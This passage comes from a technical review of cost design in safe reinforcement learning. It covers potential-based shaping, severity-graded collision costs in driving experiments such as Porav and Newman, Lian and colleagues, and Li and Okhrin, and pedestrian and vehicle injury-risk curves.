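Redistribution is an example of a more general method, called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ(s), known as the potential, which gives each state a number. It might be higher for states closer to a hazard. At each step, the designer adds

Fₜ = γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

to the original cost, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted sum of these added terms is

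Σₜ γᵗFₜ = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves

Σₜ γᵗFₜ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The shaped total is then

C′(π) = C(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

The policy has no influence on where the episode starts, so E[Φ(s₀)] is the same for every policy. It follows that

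C(π) ≤ d exactly when C′(π) ≤ d − E[Φ(s₀)].

Shaping changes the cost of individual steps, but the same policies count as safe as long as the designer moves the limit by this constant. If the potential is positive at the start and the designer leaves the limit where it was, the constraint becomes looser. Achiam and colleagues derive the same identity for rewards in an appendix and connect it to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that this kind of shaping does not change the optimal policy.

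Suppose Φ is the sigmoid used by Kim and colleagues and there is no discounting. When the robot moves from 0.6 to 0.4 metres from the centre of a hazard, the potential rises from 0.02 to 0.12, which adds 0.10 to the cost. Waiting there adds nothing, and moving back to 0.6 metres subtracts 0.10. The agent gets an immediate signal when it approaches, but retreating cancels the added cost, so a visit that ends without a violation adds nothing to the total.

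In redistribution, the predicted total acts as the potential, although it depends on the whole recording so far, not just the current state. The prediction starts at zero, so the limit does not have to change.

The derivation also explains a failure in the AutoCost experiments. The cost that went negative when the robot moved away is a potential-based term in which Φ is minus the distance to the nearest constraint. The experiments replaced the original cost with this term instead of adding the two. Without discounting, the term sums to the starting distance minus the final distance. A limit of zero then only requires the robot to finish, on average, at least as far from the nearest constraint as it began, and it can drive through any number of hazards on the way. AutoCost attributes the failure to the negative values, but these are harmless when the term is added to the original cost.

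Potential-based shaping does not guarantee that an agent will learn faster. A poor choice of Φ can produce misleading signals at individual steps, even though they cancel out by the end of the episode. The method also doesn't suit algorithms that require every cost to be zero or more.

### When shaping changes which policies count as safe

The sigmoid has a different effect when it replaces the indicator, because its costs add up over time instead of cancelling. Suppose a robot waits for 100 steps at 0.4 metres from the centre of a hazard with a 0.2-metre radius. The sigmoid cost is 0.12 per step, or about 12 in total, while the indicator cost is zero because the robot never enters the hazard.

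A second robot drives straight through the centre at 2 metres per second and spends about 10 time steps of 0.02 seconds each inside.

| Behaviour | Indicator | Sigmoid instead of indicator | Indicator plus potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits 100 steps at 0.4 m, then leaves | 0 | About 12 | 0 |
| Crosses the centre at 2 m/s | 10 | About 10.6 | 10 |

The last column uses the sigmoid as the potential, without discounting, and assumes both robots start and finish far from any hazard. Under the sigmoid cost alone, the robot that drives through the hazard looks safer than the one that waits outside.

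The sigmoid also changes what the cost limit means. Kim and colleagues set the limit at an average cost of 0.025 per step. With an indicator cost, this would let the robot spend 2.5% of its time inside a hazard. With the sigmoid, a robot that stays 0.57 metres from the nearest hazard's centre throughout the episode reaches the limit without entering a hazard. Their goal task has eight hazards, so an agent may have to give up reward to avoid places where it would do no harm.

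The sigmoid can also be too lenient. A step just inside a hazard's edge has a cost of slightly more than 0.5, so 40 such steps in a 1,000-step episode add about 21 to the total. If the robot keeps well away from hazards for the rest of the episode, its sigmoid total stays below 25, although its indicator total is 40.

The added terms in CPO and AutoCost can't cause this second error. They are never negative, so any policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets the same limit on the original cost. The only error they can cause is ruling out safe policies, and how many they rule out depends on the size of the margin.

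A shaped cost can therefore help an agent learn but be misleading as a measurement. AutoCost trains agents on the combined cost but ranks them on the original. The cost rates that Kim and colleagues report for the goal task are averages of the sigmoid, so they aren't comparable with rates from Safety Gym's indicator. To compare them, a researcher would have to rerun the trained policies and count the steps inside hazards.

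## Experiments with costs graded by severity

A fair test of severity grading would train two agents under identical conditions, except that only one receives a higher cost for worse contacts, and then measure how severe each agent's contacts are. Porav and Newman came close to this in 2019. Most later experiments also made other changes, usually adding a signal that warns the agent before a collision.

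### A fixed penalty and an injury-based penalty

Porav and Newman trained their policies in CARLA, a driving simulator. In each scenario, a pedestrian or another car was on course to collide with the agent's car in 0.25 to 1.5 seconds, at up to 30 metres per second, and did nothing to avoid it. The policies took simplified camera images as input and could steer as well as brake.

One policy received a penalty of one for each person involved in a collision. For the other policy, the penalty was the sum of those people's estimated risks of death:

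pedestrian: 1 / (1 + exp(6.9 − 0.09v))

car occupant: (Δv / 71)⁴, up to a maximum of 1.

Here v is the impact speed in kilometres per hour, and Δv, or delta-v, is the change in the car's velocity during the collision, in miles per hour. Both formulas come from earlier crash studies. The injury-based penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.015 at 30 kilometres per hour, 0.18 at 60 and 0.89 at 100. The fixed penalty is 1 at every speed. The injury-based penalty also depends on who is at risk, since a delta-v of 60 kilometres per hour adds only 0.076 for a car occupant.

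Both penalties apply only when a collision happens, so neither policy gets an earlier warning than the other. Since neither reward has any other term, a difference between the two policies must come from the size of the penalties or from chance in training.

Porav and Newman compared both policies with a car that only braked in a straight line. They tested all three on the same scenarios and scored them with the two injury formulas. The table gives the estimated risk of severe injury, in per cent, for the scenarios with the least time to react.

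| Time left | Speed | Pedestrian: braking only | Pedestrian: fixed penalty | Pedestrian: injury penalty | Occupant: braking only | Occupant: fixed penalty | Occupant: injury penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m/s | 0.886 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 s | 20 m/s | 5.40 | 2.462 | 1.087 | 0.372 | 0.467 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 6.08 | 2.860 | 3.487 | 0.829 | 0.579 | 0.663 |
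| 0.75 s | 10 m/s | 0.263 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 s | 20 m/s | 0.360 | 0.189 | 0.172 | 0.603 | 0.754 | 0.124 |
| 0.75 s | 30 m/s | 1.650 | 1.799 | 1.633 | 1.240 | 0.495 | 0.0 |

Neither trained policy put pedestrians at any measured risk with a full second left. Across all twelve published combinations of speed and time, pedestrian risk averaged 1.30% for braking only, 0.62% for the fixed penalty and 0.54% for the injury penalty. Most of the improvement for pedestrians therefore came from training a policy that could steer, and grading the penalty added little. For car occupants, the averages were 0.28%, 0.20% and 0.07%, so grading made a much larger difference. At 20 metres per second with a second or less left, the fixed-penalty policy was worse for occupants than braking in a straight line.

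An agent trained to reduce a number should do well when scored by that number. The comparison shows that an agent can learn from an injury-based penalty and that training with a fixed penalty does not automatically produce the same result, but it can't show that the formulas measure injury correctly.

The size of the advantage also depends on the risk formulas. Average occupant risk was about 66% lower with the injury-trained policy than with the fixed-penalty one. The formula raises delta-v to the fourth power, so a 24% reduction in delta-v would produce that difference if all of it came from gentler collisions. If risk were calculated from the square of delta-v instead, the same reduction would lower it by only about 42%.

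At 30 metres per second with half a second left, the injury-trained policy did worse than the fixed-penalty policy for both pedestrians and occupants. Because it had been trained to reduce injury, this result suggests that training had not found the best policy. Porav and Newman report one figure for each condition, with no spread across training runs, so some of the differences that favour the injury-trained policy could also be due to chance.

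The injury-trained policy did not obviously accept many gentle collisions, which is one worry about graded costs. It hit pedestrians in 21.8% of scenarios with half a second left, in 5.0% with 0.75 seconds, and in none with 1.1 seconds or more. Porav and Newman show the fixed-penalty policy's collision rates only as colour maps of the improvement over braking, so it is hard to tell how far the injury-trained policy avoided more collisions than the fixed-penalty policy and how far it made them milder.

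### Fewer collisions but more harm

In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) report collision rates and severity for a line of three vehicles. The front vehicle brakes suddenly, and the rear one brakes as hard as it can after a short delay. The agent controls the middle vehicle, which can hit the one in front or be hit from behind. Braking as hard as possible is often a bad choice for the agent, because the middle vehicle has better brakes than the rear one.

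One driving experiment bases harm on the square of two vehicles' closing speed at impact and divides that harm between the vehicles according to their masses. The agent's reward includes a penalty proportional to this squared speed, penalties for a short time to collision, a small gap and jerky control, and a bonus for finishing without a collision.

In 10,000 random scenarios, braking as hard as possible led to a collision 93.9% of the time, with an average harm of 33.6. An older method, which calculates the best constant braking force, led to a collision 85.2% of the time, with an average harm of 9.9. Braking as hard as possible caused about 10% more collisions than the older method, but its average harm was 3.4 times as high.

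Another test, with 5,000 scenarios, reversed the ranking. Wang and colleagues chose a partly trained agent to represent the imperfect policies people might use in practice.

| Method | Collision rate | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant braking force | 85.26% | 9.85 |
| Partly trained agent | 74.74% | 12.23 |
| Whichever of the two has the lower predicted harm | 59.9% | 7.36 |

The partly trained agent had fewer collisions than the constant-braking method but did more harm because the vehicles hit each other harder. This is direct evidence that two controllers can rank differently by collision count than by severity.

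Combining the two methods worked best, and with fully trained agents it reduced average harm to about 5.7 in the 10,000-scenario test. But the combined method compares predicted harm before choosing how to brake, so part of its advantage comes from that choice rather than from training. The experiment also doesn't show whether the graded penalty helped the agent, because no agent was trained with a fixed penalty for comparison.

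### A cost based on whether the car can still stay safe

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to build a graded cost. This mathematical method uses the way a vehicle moves and the limits of its controls to identify states in which it is too late to avoid a collision. A car sliding towards an obstacle on ice, for example, may be in such a state before it touches anything.

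They began with a function h(s), which is positive if the car overlaps an obstacle or its sideways motion is unstable, and negative otherwise. V(s) is the highest value of h the car will reach within a set time, assuming the best possible control and the worst disturbances the model allows. The car can stay safe for the whole period if V(s) is zero or less, but if V(s) is positive, even perfect driving might not prevent a violation.

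Leaving disturbances aside, V follows the rule

V(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. The worst moment is either now or later, and the controller picks the action that makes the later part as mild as possible.

Calculating V exactly is impractical for a realistic car, so Jiang and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate it. Their data came from more than 300 avoidance runs by five professional test drivers. At higher speeds, the estimated unsafe region stretched further in front of the obstacle, as expected from longer braking distances.

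The cost for the agent is

c(s) = min{1, max{0, V(s)/ε}},

where ε sets how quickly the cost rises. If ε is 0.2, the cost is zero at V = −0.1, 0.25 at V = 0.05 and one at V = 0.2 or above. It stays at zero as long as the car can remain safe, which avoids the problem of charging an agent for waiting harmlessly near a hazard.

This cost grades severity only in a limited sense. V measures how far the car will overlap an obstacle or how unstable it will become, and neither is an estimate of injury. All values of V above ε have the same cost. The cost can also be positive before any contact, so it is partly an early warning.

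Jiang and colleagues argue that a binary cost would discard information about how severe a violation is. They compared three agents on a simulated slippery road and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The damped penalty update in the table is the PID method that Stooke and colleagues proposed to reduce oscillations.

| Cost based on | Penalty update | Collision-free | Reached the goal | Average highest V |
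|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | Damped | 100% | 100% | −0.019 |
| h | Damped | 100% | 70% | −0.001 |
| V | Standard | 100% | 90% | −0.017 |

Replacing V with h removes the ability to look ahead, but the cost still rises continuously from zero to one. The difference between 100% and 70% is therefore evidence about foresight, not grading, and the sample of ten seeds is small. To test the argument about binary costs, Jiang and colleagues would have needed a fourth agent whose cost was one whenever V was positive and zero otherwise.

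The highest V in each run averaged below zero for all three agents. If V never rises above zero during a run, the graded and binary costs based on it are both zero throughout. In this task, grading could therefore matter mainly during training, by helping the agent find a policy that stayed safe.

Jiang and colleagues also tested their policy in a real car on a slippery track at about 15 metres per second. The policy avoided the obstacle with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 metres per second, compared with 1.24 for a conventional planning and control system. This supports the policy as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of its costs, because the two systems differ in many other ways.

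### Multiplying the chance of a collision by its harm

Other designs multiply the estimated probability of a collision by its estimated severity. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added such a cost to a binary one. The agent drives through a simulated junction while a cyclist runs a red light, one car follows a metre behind and another drives alongside.

For each of these three road users, the agent has two costs with separate limits. The collision cost is 50 if the agent's car hits that road user and zero otherwise. The risk cost is 5 × P × H, where

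P = (1 − TTC/1.5)² if the time to collision is between 0 and 1.5 seconds, and zero if it is longer;

H = m / (M + m) × closing speed.

TTC is the time to collision in seconds, M is the mass of the agent's car and m is the mass of the other road user. The closing speed depends on both speeds and the angle between the two paths. H is the delta-v of the agent's own car, so it measures how hard a collision would jolt the people inside.

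This makes H a poor measure of harm to cyclists. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travels at 10 metres per second and a cyclist with a total mass of 90 kilograms crosses its path at 6 metres per second. The closing speed is about 11.7 metres per second, but H is only 0.66, because the cyclist barely slows the car. The cyclist's delta-v would be about 11 metres per second. If a second 1,500-kilogram car crossed at the same speed, H would be 5.8. With 0.75 seconds left, the risk cost is 0.8 for the cyclist and 7.3 for the car. An agent minimising only this cost would have a stronger incentive to avoid the car than the cyclist.

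BAP-SRL, where BAP stands for Bayesian adaptive priority, corrects for this by changing the weight of each cost during training. A cost gets more weight if its limit has been hard to meet, if the current action looks riskier than usual, or if the cost concerns the cyclist. When Lian and colleagues removed the built-in priority for the cyclist, collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9% of test episodes, and collisions overall rose from 9% to 18%.

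| Method | Any collision | Collision with cyclist | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 16% | 0.53 |
| CRPO version of PPO-Lagrangian | 16.5% | 9% | 0.51 |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 2% | 0.48 |

BAP-SRL clearly reduced collisions, but average risk, which Lian and colleagues calculated from the risk costs, fell by only about 9% compared with PPO-Lagrangian. One likely reason is that the total is based on the car's own delta-v, so avoiding a collision with a cyclist lowers it very little.

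The collision costs also had very strict limits. A limit of 0.1 on a cost of 50 allows a collision with a given road user in one episode out of 500. BAP-SRL reduced collisions, but its rates of 2% to 4% for each road user were still 10 to 20 times what the limits allowed.

These experiments don't test whether grading the costs helped. Lian and colleagues varied how the method weighted the costs but always kept both the binary collision costs and the graded risk costs. Their reward also subtracts P × H at every step, so even the methods without cost limits had a graded signal to learn from.

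In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) include one agent without a severity-graded cost. It receives a fixed penalty of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, whatever the speed. Other agents receive the same penalties plus a cost based on the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm. The probability is estimated from predicted paths, and harm rises from zero to one with the change in velocity (delta-v) of the person or vehicle at risk. Unlike Lian and colleagues, Li and Okhrin calculate risk to other road users as well as to the agent's own car.

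The researchers' full cost covers all road users and combines the average risk, the differences in risk between users, and the greatest potential harm to anyone, regardless of how likely that harm is. A simpler cost counts only risk to the agent's own car. The table gives average predicted risks in 75 recorded traffic scenarios that the researchers kept out of training.

| What the agent learned from | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
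|---|---|---|
| Fixed collision penalties | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Fixed penalties, with own-car risk subtracted from reward | 0.164 | 0.040 |
| Fixed penalties, with the all-user cost subtracted from reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Full method, own-car risk limited to 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Full method, all-user cost limited to 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The agents in the first three rows use the same learning algorithm, so the drop from 0.398 to about 0.16 comes from adding the graded cost. But that cost also signals danger before a collision, while the fixed penalties apply only afterwards. A cost based on P alone might have produced much of the same improvement.

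The own-car results make this more plausible. Subtracting only the risk to the agent's own car reduced risk to others almost as much as subtracting the cost for everyone. The agent may have mainly learned to avoid dangerous situations of any kind, with less need to learn whose injuries would be worse.

Li and Okhrin's measure is also a prediction. In one left-turn scenario, the agent with fixed penalties came within 0.4 seconds of a collision and the predicted risk rose to 0.7, but no collision occurred. The averages include such near-misses, so they can't show how hard the agents hit other road users when they did collide. The graded agents again had the advantage of learning from quantities closely related to the test measure.

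Researchers commonly recommend combining a graded collision penalty with a penalty for risky driving before a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues advise designers to use a collision penalty that can vary with severity and a continuous penalty for risky driving, such as one based on time to collision. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses a collision penalty that depends on the car's speed as a fraction of its maximum, along with a "risk field" around other vehicles and obstacles. Using both penalties is sensible if the aim is to train a good driver, but it makes the effect of severity grading hard to isolate.

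### Severity weights and false alarms

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) used severity weights to train a classifier. The classifier uses the last second of movement and sensor data to predict whether the robot will fail in the next five seconds, but it does not control the robot.

Ferzana gave a cost of 1 to straying from the path, 5 to coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle and 25 to a collision. In the fixed scheme, each training example has a weight of 1 + 2c, where c is its cost, so a collision example has a weight of 51, a near-miss 11 and an uneventful example 1. An adaptive scheme raises the weights further if the robot is moving fast, is close to an obstacle or has unreliable sensor readings. Before the final rescaling, a collision example can have a weight from 38.5 to 601.

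The main simulation of 2,000 episodes produced no collisions, so Ferzana weakened the robot's obstacle avoidance and ran another 600 episodes, 108 of which ended in contact. The baseline in the table corrects for the rarity of failures but ignores their severity.

| Weighting | Share of collision examples detected | Cost of missed collisions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severity weights | 0.850 | 1,000 | 0.235 |
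| Fixed severity weights | 0.966 | 225 | 0.413 |
| Adaptive severity weights | 0.984 | 105 | 0.799 |

Each missed collision example adds 25 to the cost, so these costs correspond to about 40, 9 and 4 misses in an average test set. With adaptive instead of fixed weights, the classifier catches about five more collision examples, but it raises false alarms for 80% of safe examples instead of 41%. Ferzana considers the fixed weights more practical for most uses.

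A classifier that raises the alarm more readily will catch more collisions even if it is no better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones. To check for this, Ferzana returned to the main simulation and set both weighting schemes to a false-alarm rate of about 0.333. The fixed scheme then detected 98.4% of near-misses and the adaptive one 98.6%, so almost all the advantage of the adaptive weights had come from raising the alarm more readily.

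That check compares two severity-weighted classifiers, so it doesn't show how an unweighted classifier would do at the same false-alarm rate. When false-alarm rates weren't matched, lowering the unweighted classifier's alarm threshold raised detection of near-misses from 85.1% to 91.8% but also produced more false alarms. The choice of model also mattered, as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, detected 99.8% of near-misses without severity weights, leaving almost no room for improvement.

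If a designer replaces a collision cost of one with a harm estimate that averages 0.2 per collision but keeps the same cost limit, the limit allows about five times as many collisions of average severity. If the designer instead raises the costs without raising the limit, the agent becomes more cautious everywhere. Either change could be mistaken for an effect of grading costs by severity.

### Separating severity from early warning

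Designers can change when a cost applies without changing how it depends on severity. In the risk cost used by Lian and colleagues, P rises as a collision approaches, and H is higher for a collision that would be worse for the agent's car. If H were replaced with a constant, the cost would still rise before a collision but would no longer depend on severity. An experiment with four agents could separate the effects of timing and severity.

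| | Cost only at a collision | Cost before a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Severity ignored | 1 | P × average harm |
| Severity included | Harm of that collision | P × harm of that collision |

Comparing the two rows within a column tests the effect of grading costs by severity, and comparing the columns within a row tests the effect of early warning. Porav and Newman's two policies roughly match the two entries in the first column, but none of the later experiments compares the two entries in the second.

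| Study | Closest comparison | Does it isolate severity grading? |
|---|---|---|
| Porav and Newman | Fixed penalty per person and injury-based penalty | Mostly, though the graded penalty also treats pedestrians and occupants differently |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained agent and calculated braking | No, the whole controller changes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Present safety and predicted safety | No, both costs are graded |
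| Lian and colleagues | Different weights for the same costs | No, every agent has graded signals |
| Li and Okhrin | Fixed penalties with and without a graded cost | No, the graded cost also adds early warning |
| Ferzana | Classifiers with and without severity weights | Partly, but false-alarm rates also change |

A single experiment from 2019 therefore provides most of the evidence that grading itself makes a trained agent's collisions less severe. There is stronger evidence that severity needs to be measured separately from the number of collisions, because Wang and colleagues found a case in which the controller with fewer collisions did more harm.

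A new comparison would also need to match the agents' overall caution. Researchers could adjust the cost limits until both agents had the same collision rate, then compare the severity of their collisions. They should repeat the training with several random seeds and measure severity in a way that neither agent was trained on. For example, if the graded cost used squared speed, they could score the collisions with an injury formula.

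Porav and Newman report estimated injury, and Li and Okhrin report predicted risk, each for a policy trained with fixed penalties in the reward. None of these studies trained an agent with only an indicator cost under a cost limit, the usual arrangement in Safety Gym, and then measured how severe its contacts were. Researchers could measure this severity by rerunning existing policies and recording the robot's speed just before each contact.

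## From a simulated contact to injury in a person

Ray and colleagues wanted to prevent robots from injuring people, and gave "do not physically strike a human" as an example of a cost that applies whatever job a robot is doing. But Safety Gym contains no humans. The nearest thing is the gremlin, a small box that moves around the floor. A designer could replace its binary contact cost with one based on the force of the contact, but that would only measure how hard the robot hits a box.

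The box is also extremely light. Safety Gym's settings give gremlins a half-size of 0.1 and a density of 0.001. MuJoCo leaves the units to the user but recommends metres, kilograms and seconds, and its default density of 1,000 is that of water in those units. Comments in Safety Gym's code also use metres. A cube with sides of 0.2 metres has a volume of 0.008 cubic metres, so its mass is

0.008 m³ × 0.001 kg/m³ = 0.000008 kg.

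The box has a mass of 8 milligrams, which is less than that of a grain of rice and about a thousandth of that of the air the box would displace. Vases have the same size and density.

A gremlin is a box tied by a constraint to an invisible guide that carries it round a circle, so it doesn't just fly off when the robot hits it. The force of the collision therefore depends on how stiff this constraint is and how soft the designer has made the contact, and neither setting represents a property of the human body.

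The simulator can still supply the robot's speed relative to the gremlin just before they touch. If the designer decides that the gremlin stands for, say, an adult pedestrian, the designer can then estimate the injury from that speed and data on real collisions.

### From contact to probability

An estimate of injury needs four pieces of information:

1. The contact: what touched what, and when the contact began.
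2. A physical quantity that predicts injury, such as impact speed, delta-v, force or pressure.
3. The person and the part of the body, since the same blow can bruise an adult's thigh and fracture a child's skull.
4. The probability of an injury at each level of severity, given everything above.

An indicator cost depends only on whether contact occurs. A cost based on squared speed also depends on speed, but at a given speed it is the same for every person and every part of the body.

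A risk curve has to be used with the physical quantity it was fitted to. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022), a paper on choosing paths for self-driving cars, compares two published curves for the risk of death to a 40-year-old pedestrian. One uses the car's speed at impact and the other its travelling speed. The curves differ because drivers usually brake before they hit someone. A designer who put the travelling speed into the impact-speed curve would overestimate the risk.

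### Injury levels and a risk curve

Crash researchers rate injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), whose levels are 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) and 6 (almost always fatal). A person's highest score is called the maximum AIS, or MAIS, and "MAIS 3+" means that at least one injury was serious or worse. The scale only ranks injuries by severity, so level 4 isn't twice as bad as level 2.

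An injury risk curve usually has the logistic form

p(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bv))),

where v is the impact speed and p is the probability of an injury at or above a chosen level. Researchers choose a and b to fit data from accidents or laboratory tests. The probability reaches 50% at v = −a/b, and each extra unit of speed multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(b).

Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted curves to 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit someone aged 16 or over at 5 kilometres per hour or more. With the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front end at their sample averages, the expressions that take the place of a + bv are:

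- moderate injury or worse: 0.686 + 0.083(v − 42.79)
- serious injury or worse: −0.460 + 0.091(v − 42.79)
- death: −3.280 + 0.123(v − 42.79)

Speeds are in kilometres per hour, and 42.79 is the average impact speed in the sample. The formulas give the following probabilities.

| Impact speed | Moderate or worse | Serious or worse | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 23% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 40 km/h | 61% | 33% | 2.6% |
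| 60 km/h | 89% | 75% | 24% |
| 80 km/h | 98% | 95% | 79% |
| 100 km/h | 99.6% | 99% | 98% |

The speeds on these curves for particular risks differ by one or two kilometres per hour from those Monfort and Mueller report, because the published coefficients are rounded.

Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian at 20 kilometres per hour in one episode and at 60 in another, and each contact lasts one time step. An indicator cost is 1 in both episodes. The faster collision is about 10 times as likely to cause a serious injury and about 100 times as likely to kill. Squared speed is nine times as high, so here it tracks the risk of serious injury well but greatly understates the increase in the risk of death.

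### Neither a step nor a straight line

In the table, going from 20 to 40 kilometres per hour adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of death, and the next three increases of 20 kilometres per hour add 21, 55 and 19 points. A straight line would add the same amount each time, and a step would add the whole risk at a single speed. A threshold at 24 kilometres per hour, where Monfort and Mueller put the risk of serious injury at 10%, would treat collisions at 25 and 80 kilometres per hour as equally bad.

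A designer therefore has to apply the curve to each collision separately, because the risk at the average speed can be far from the average risk. If all of a policy's collisions happen at 40 kilometres per hour, the average risk of death is 2.6%. If half happen at 20 and half at 60, the average speed is still 40 but the average risk is 12%. At high speeds, using the average speed can overstate the risk instead. The risk is 79% when every collision happens at 80, but 61% when half happen at 60 and half at 100.

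The choice of injury level can also change which policy looks safer. In this example, each policy drives the same number of episodes.

| | Slow policy: 20 collisions at 20 km/h | Fast policy: 5 collisions at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Total binary cost, one per collision | 20 | 5 |
| Expected moderate injuries or worse | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Expected serious injuries or worse | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Expected deaths | 0.05 | 1.2 |

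The fast policy scores much better than the other policy on the binary cost. The two policies cause almost the same number of moderate or worse injuries, but the fast policy causes about 26 times as many deaths.

Setting a separate limit for each injury level avoids the need to weigh light harms against severe ones. Each collision adds its probability of death to one total, its probability of serious injury or worse to another, and so on. Slow collisions therefore still add slightly to expected deaths, as in the road-safety scheme of Warg and colleagues.

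### How much the curves differ

*Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (Tefft, 2013) used American crashes from 1994 to 1998, while Monfort and Mueller used crashes from 2015 to 2022. Their paper compares the two studies' estimates of the impact speed at each risk of death.

| Risk of death | Tefft | Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.8 km/h | 50.3 km/h |
| 25% | 52.3 km/h | 59.2 km/h |
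| 50% | 65.3 km/h | 68.0 km/h |
| 75% | 77.2 km/h | 77.1 km/h |
| 90% | 87.9 km/h | 85.9 km/h |

The curves nearly coincide at high speeds, but at 50 kilometres per hour the newer one gives a risk of death of about 10%, while interpolating between Tefft's figures gives a little over 20%. Monfort and Mueller had expected the newer crashes to be deadlier because American vehicles have grown. They suggest that the larger share of pickup trucks in Tefft's data may explain part of the difference. In German studies they cite, the risk of death reaches 10% only at 56 kilometres per hour.

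Vehicle shape explains much of the difference between the two countries. When Monfort and Mueller set the front-end height to that of a typical car, their curve came close to the German one. In their formulas, height matters more at higher speeds.

| Height of front end | Serious injury or worse at 24 km/h | Serious injury or worse at 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Typical car (75 cm) | 9% | 52% |
| Typical pickup truck (109 cm) | 11% | 91% |

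The risk of death also depends on age. In Tefft's results, a 70-year-old hit by a vehicle has about the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit by one travelling 19 kilometres per hour faster. The coefficients in the newer study imply a gap of only about 10 kilometres per hour, and its estimate of the effect of age on death is fairly uncertain.

Impact speed is also a poor indicator of what happens after the first blow. *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, by Schubert, Babisch and colleagues, covers more than 3,000 German cases, including children. The underside of the vehicle caused 6% of pedestrians' most severe injuries in collisions with passenger vehicles and 20% in collisions with trucks and buses. A simulator that ends the episode at first contact does not show whether the vehicle then runs over the person.

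### Collisions between vehicles

For people inside a vehicle, the usual predictor of injury is delta-v, the vehicle's change in velocity in the crash. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of an automated car hitting the back of a vehicle that has intruded into its path. If the two vehicles move together after the impact, each one's delta-v is the closing speed times the other vehicle's share of their combined mass, as in the risk cost that Lian and colleagues used. If a 2,000-kilogram car hits a 1,200-kilogram one at a closing speed of 36 kilometres per hour, the heavier car's velocity changes by 13.5 kilometres per hour and the lighter car's by 22.5, so the collision is worse for the people in the lighter car.

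The framework uses a separate risk curve for each vehicle, because one has a frontal impact and the other a rear impact. If the curves give probabilities g₁ and g₂, and the injuries are independent once both delta-v values are known, the probability of an injury in at least one vehicle is

1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂).

With g₁ at 2% and g₂ at 6%, the result is 7.9%. This formula counts a collision once even if it injures people in both vehicles. A designer who wants to count the vehicles in which people are injured would add the probabilities instead, which gives 0.08 per collision.

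### Penalties by kind of victim

Li and Okhrin penalized hitting a pedestrian or cyclist 1.5 times as heavily as hitting a vehicle, whatever the speed. The two risk formulas that Porav and Newman used in their injury-based penalty imply a much larger ratio. Suppose a car hits either a pedestrian or a stationary car of equal mass. If the two cars move together after the impact, each car's delta-v is half the impact speed.

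| Impact speed | Pedestrian's risk | Risk for each car occupant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.5% | 0.03% | 50 |
| 60 km/h | 18% | 0.5% | 38 |
| 100 km/h | 89% | 3.7% | 24 |

If several people were in the two cars, the ratio for the whole collision would be smaller, but usually still well above 1.5. The ratio also changes with speed, so no pair of fixed penalties can match it at every speed. Cyclists also need a separate injury-risk curve. Waymo (2024), the American driverless taxi company, found from reconstructed crashes that the risks of moderate and serious injury differ among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

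Waymo's tests take account of both the kind of victim and the severity. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver in simulated conflicts that another road user starts. In each group of scenarios, the software must do at least as well as the model on both the number of serious injury events and the number of collisions, excluding collisions in which the Waymo car is stationary or is struck only at the rear.

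A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated probability of an injury at level 3 or above reaches a threshold:

- 5% for collisions between vehicles
- 10% for cyclists, motorcyclists and most pedestrians
- 1.5% for child pedestrians.

The threshold for children is lower because the risk curves for pedestrians did not include age. Each threshold turns the estimated probability into a yes-or-no result, so a collision with an adult pedestrian counts the same whether the risk is 11% or 90%. This is still more informative than an indicator for contact alone, and the two counts together work much like two severity bands.

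Contact alone would be a crude measure of Waymo's record on real roads. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 43% of the crashes Waymo reported through December 2025 changed no vehicle's velocity by as much as 1 mile per hour. Such crashes usually leave dents and scratches. Per million miles, the company's cars had 0.71 crashes with any reported injury and 0.02 with a serious injury or a death. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers separately at each of these levels.

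### Robots on pavements

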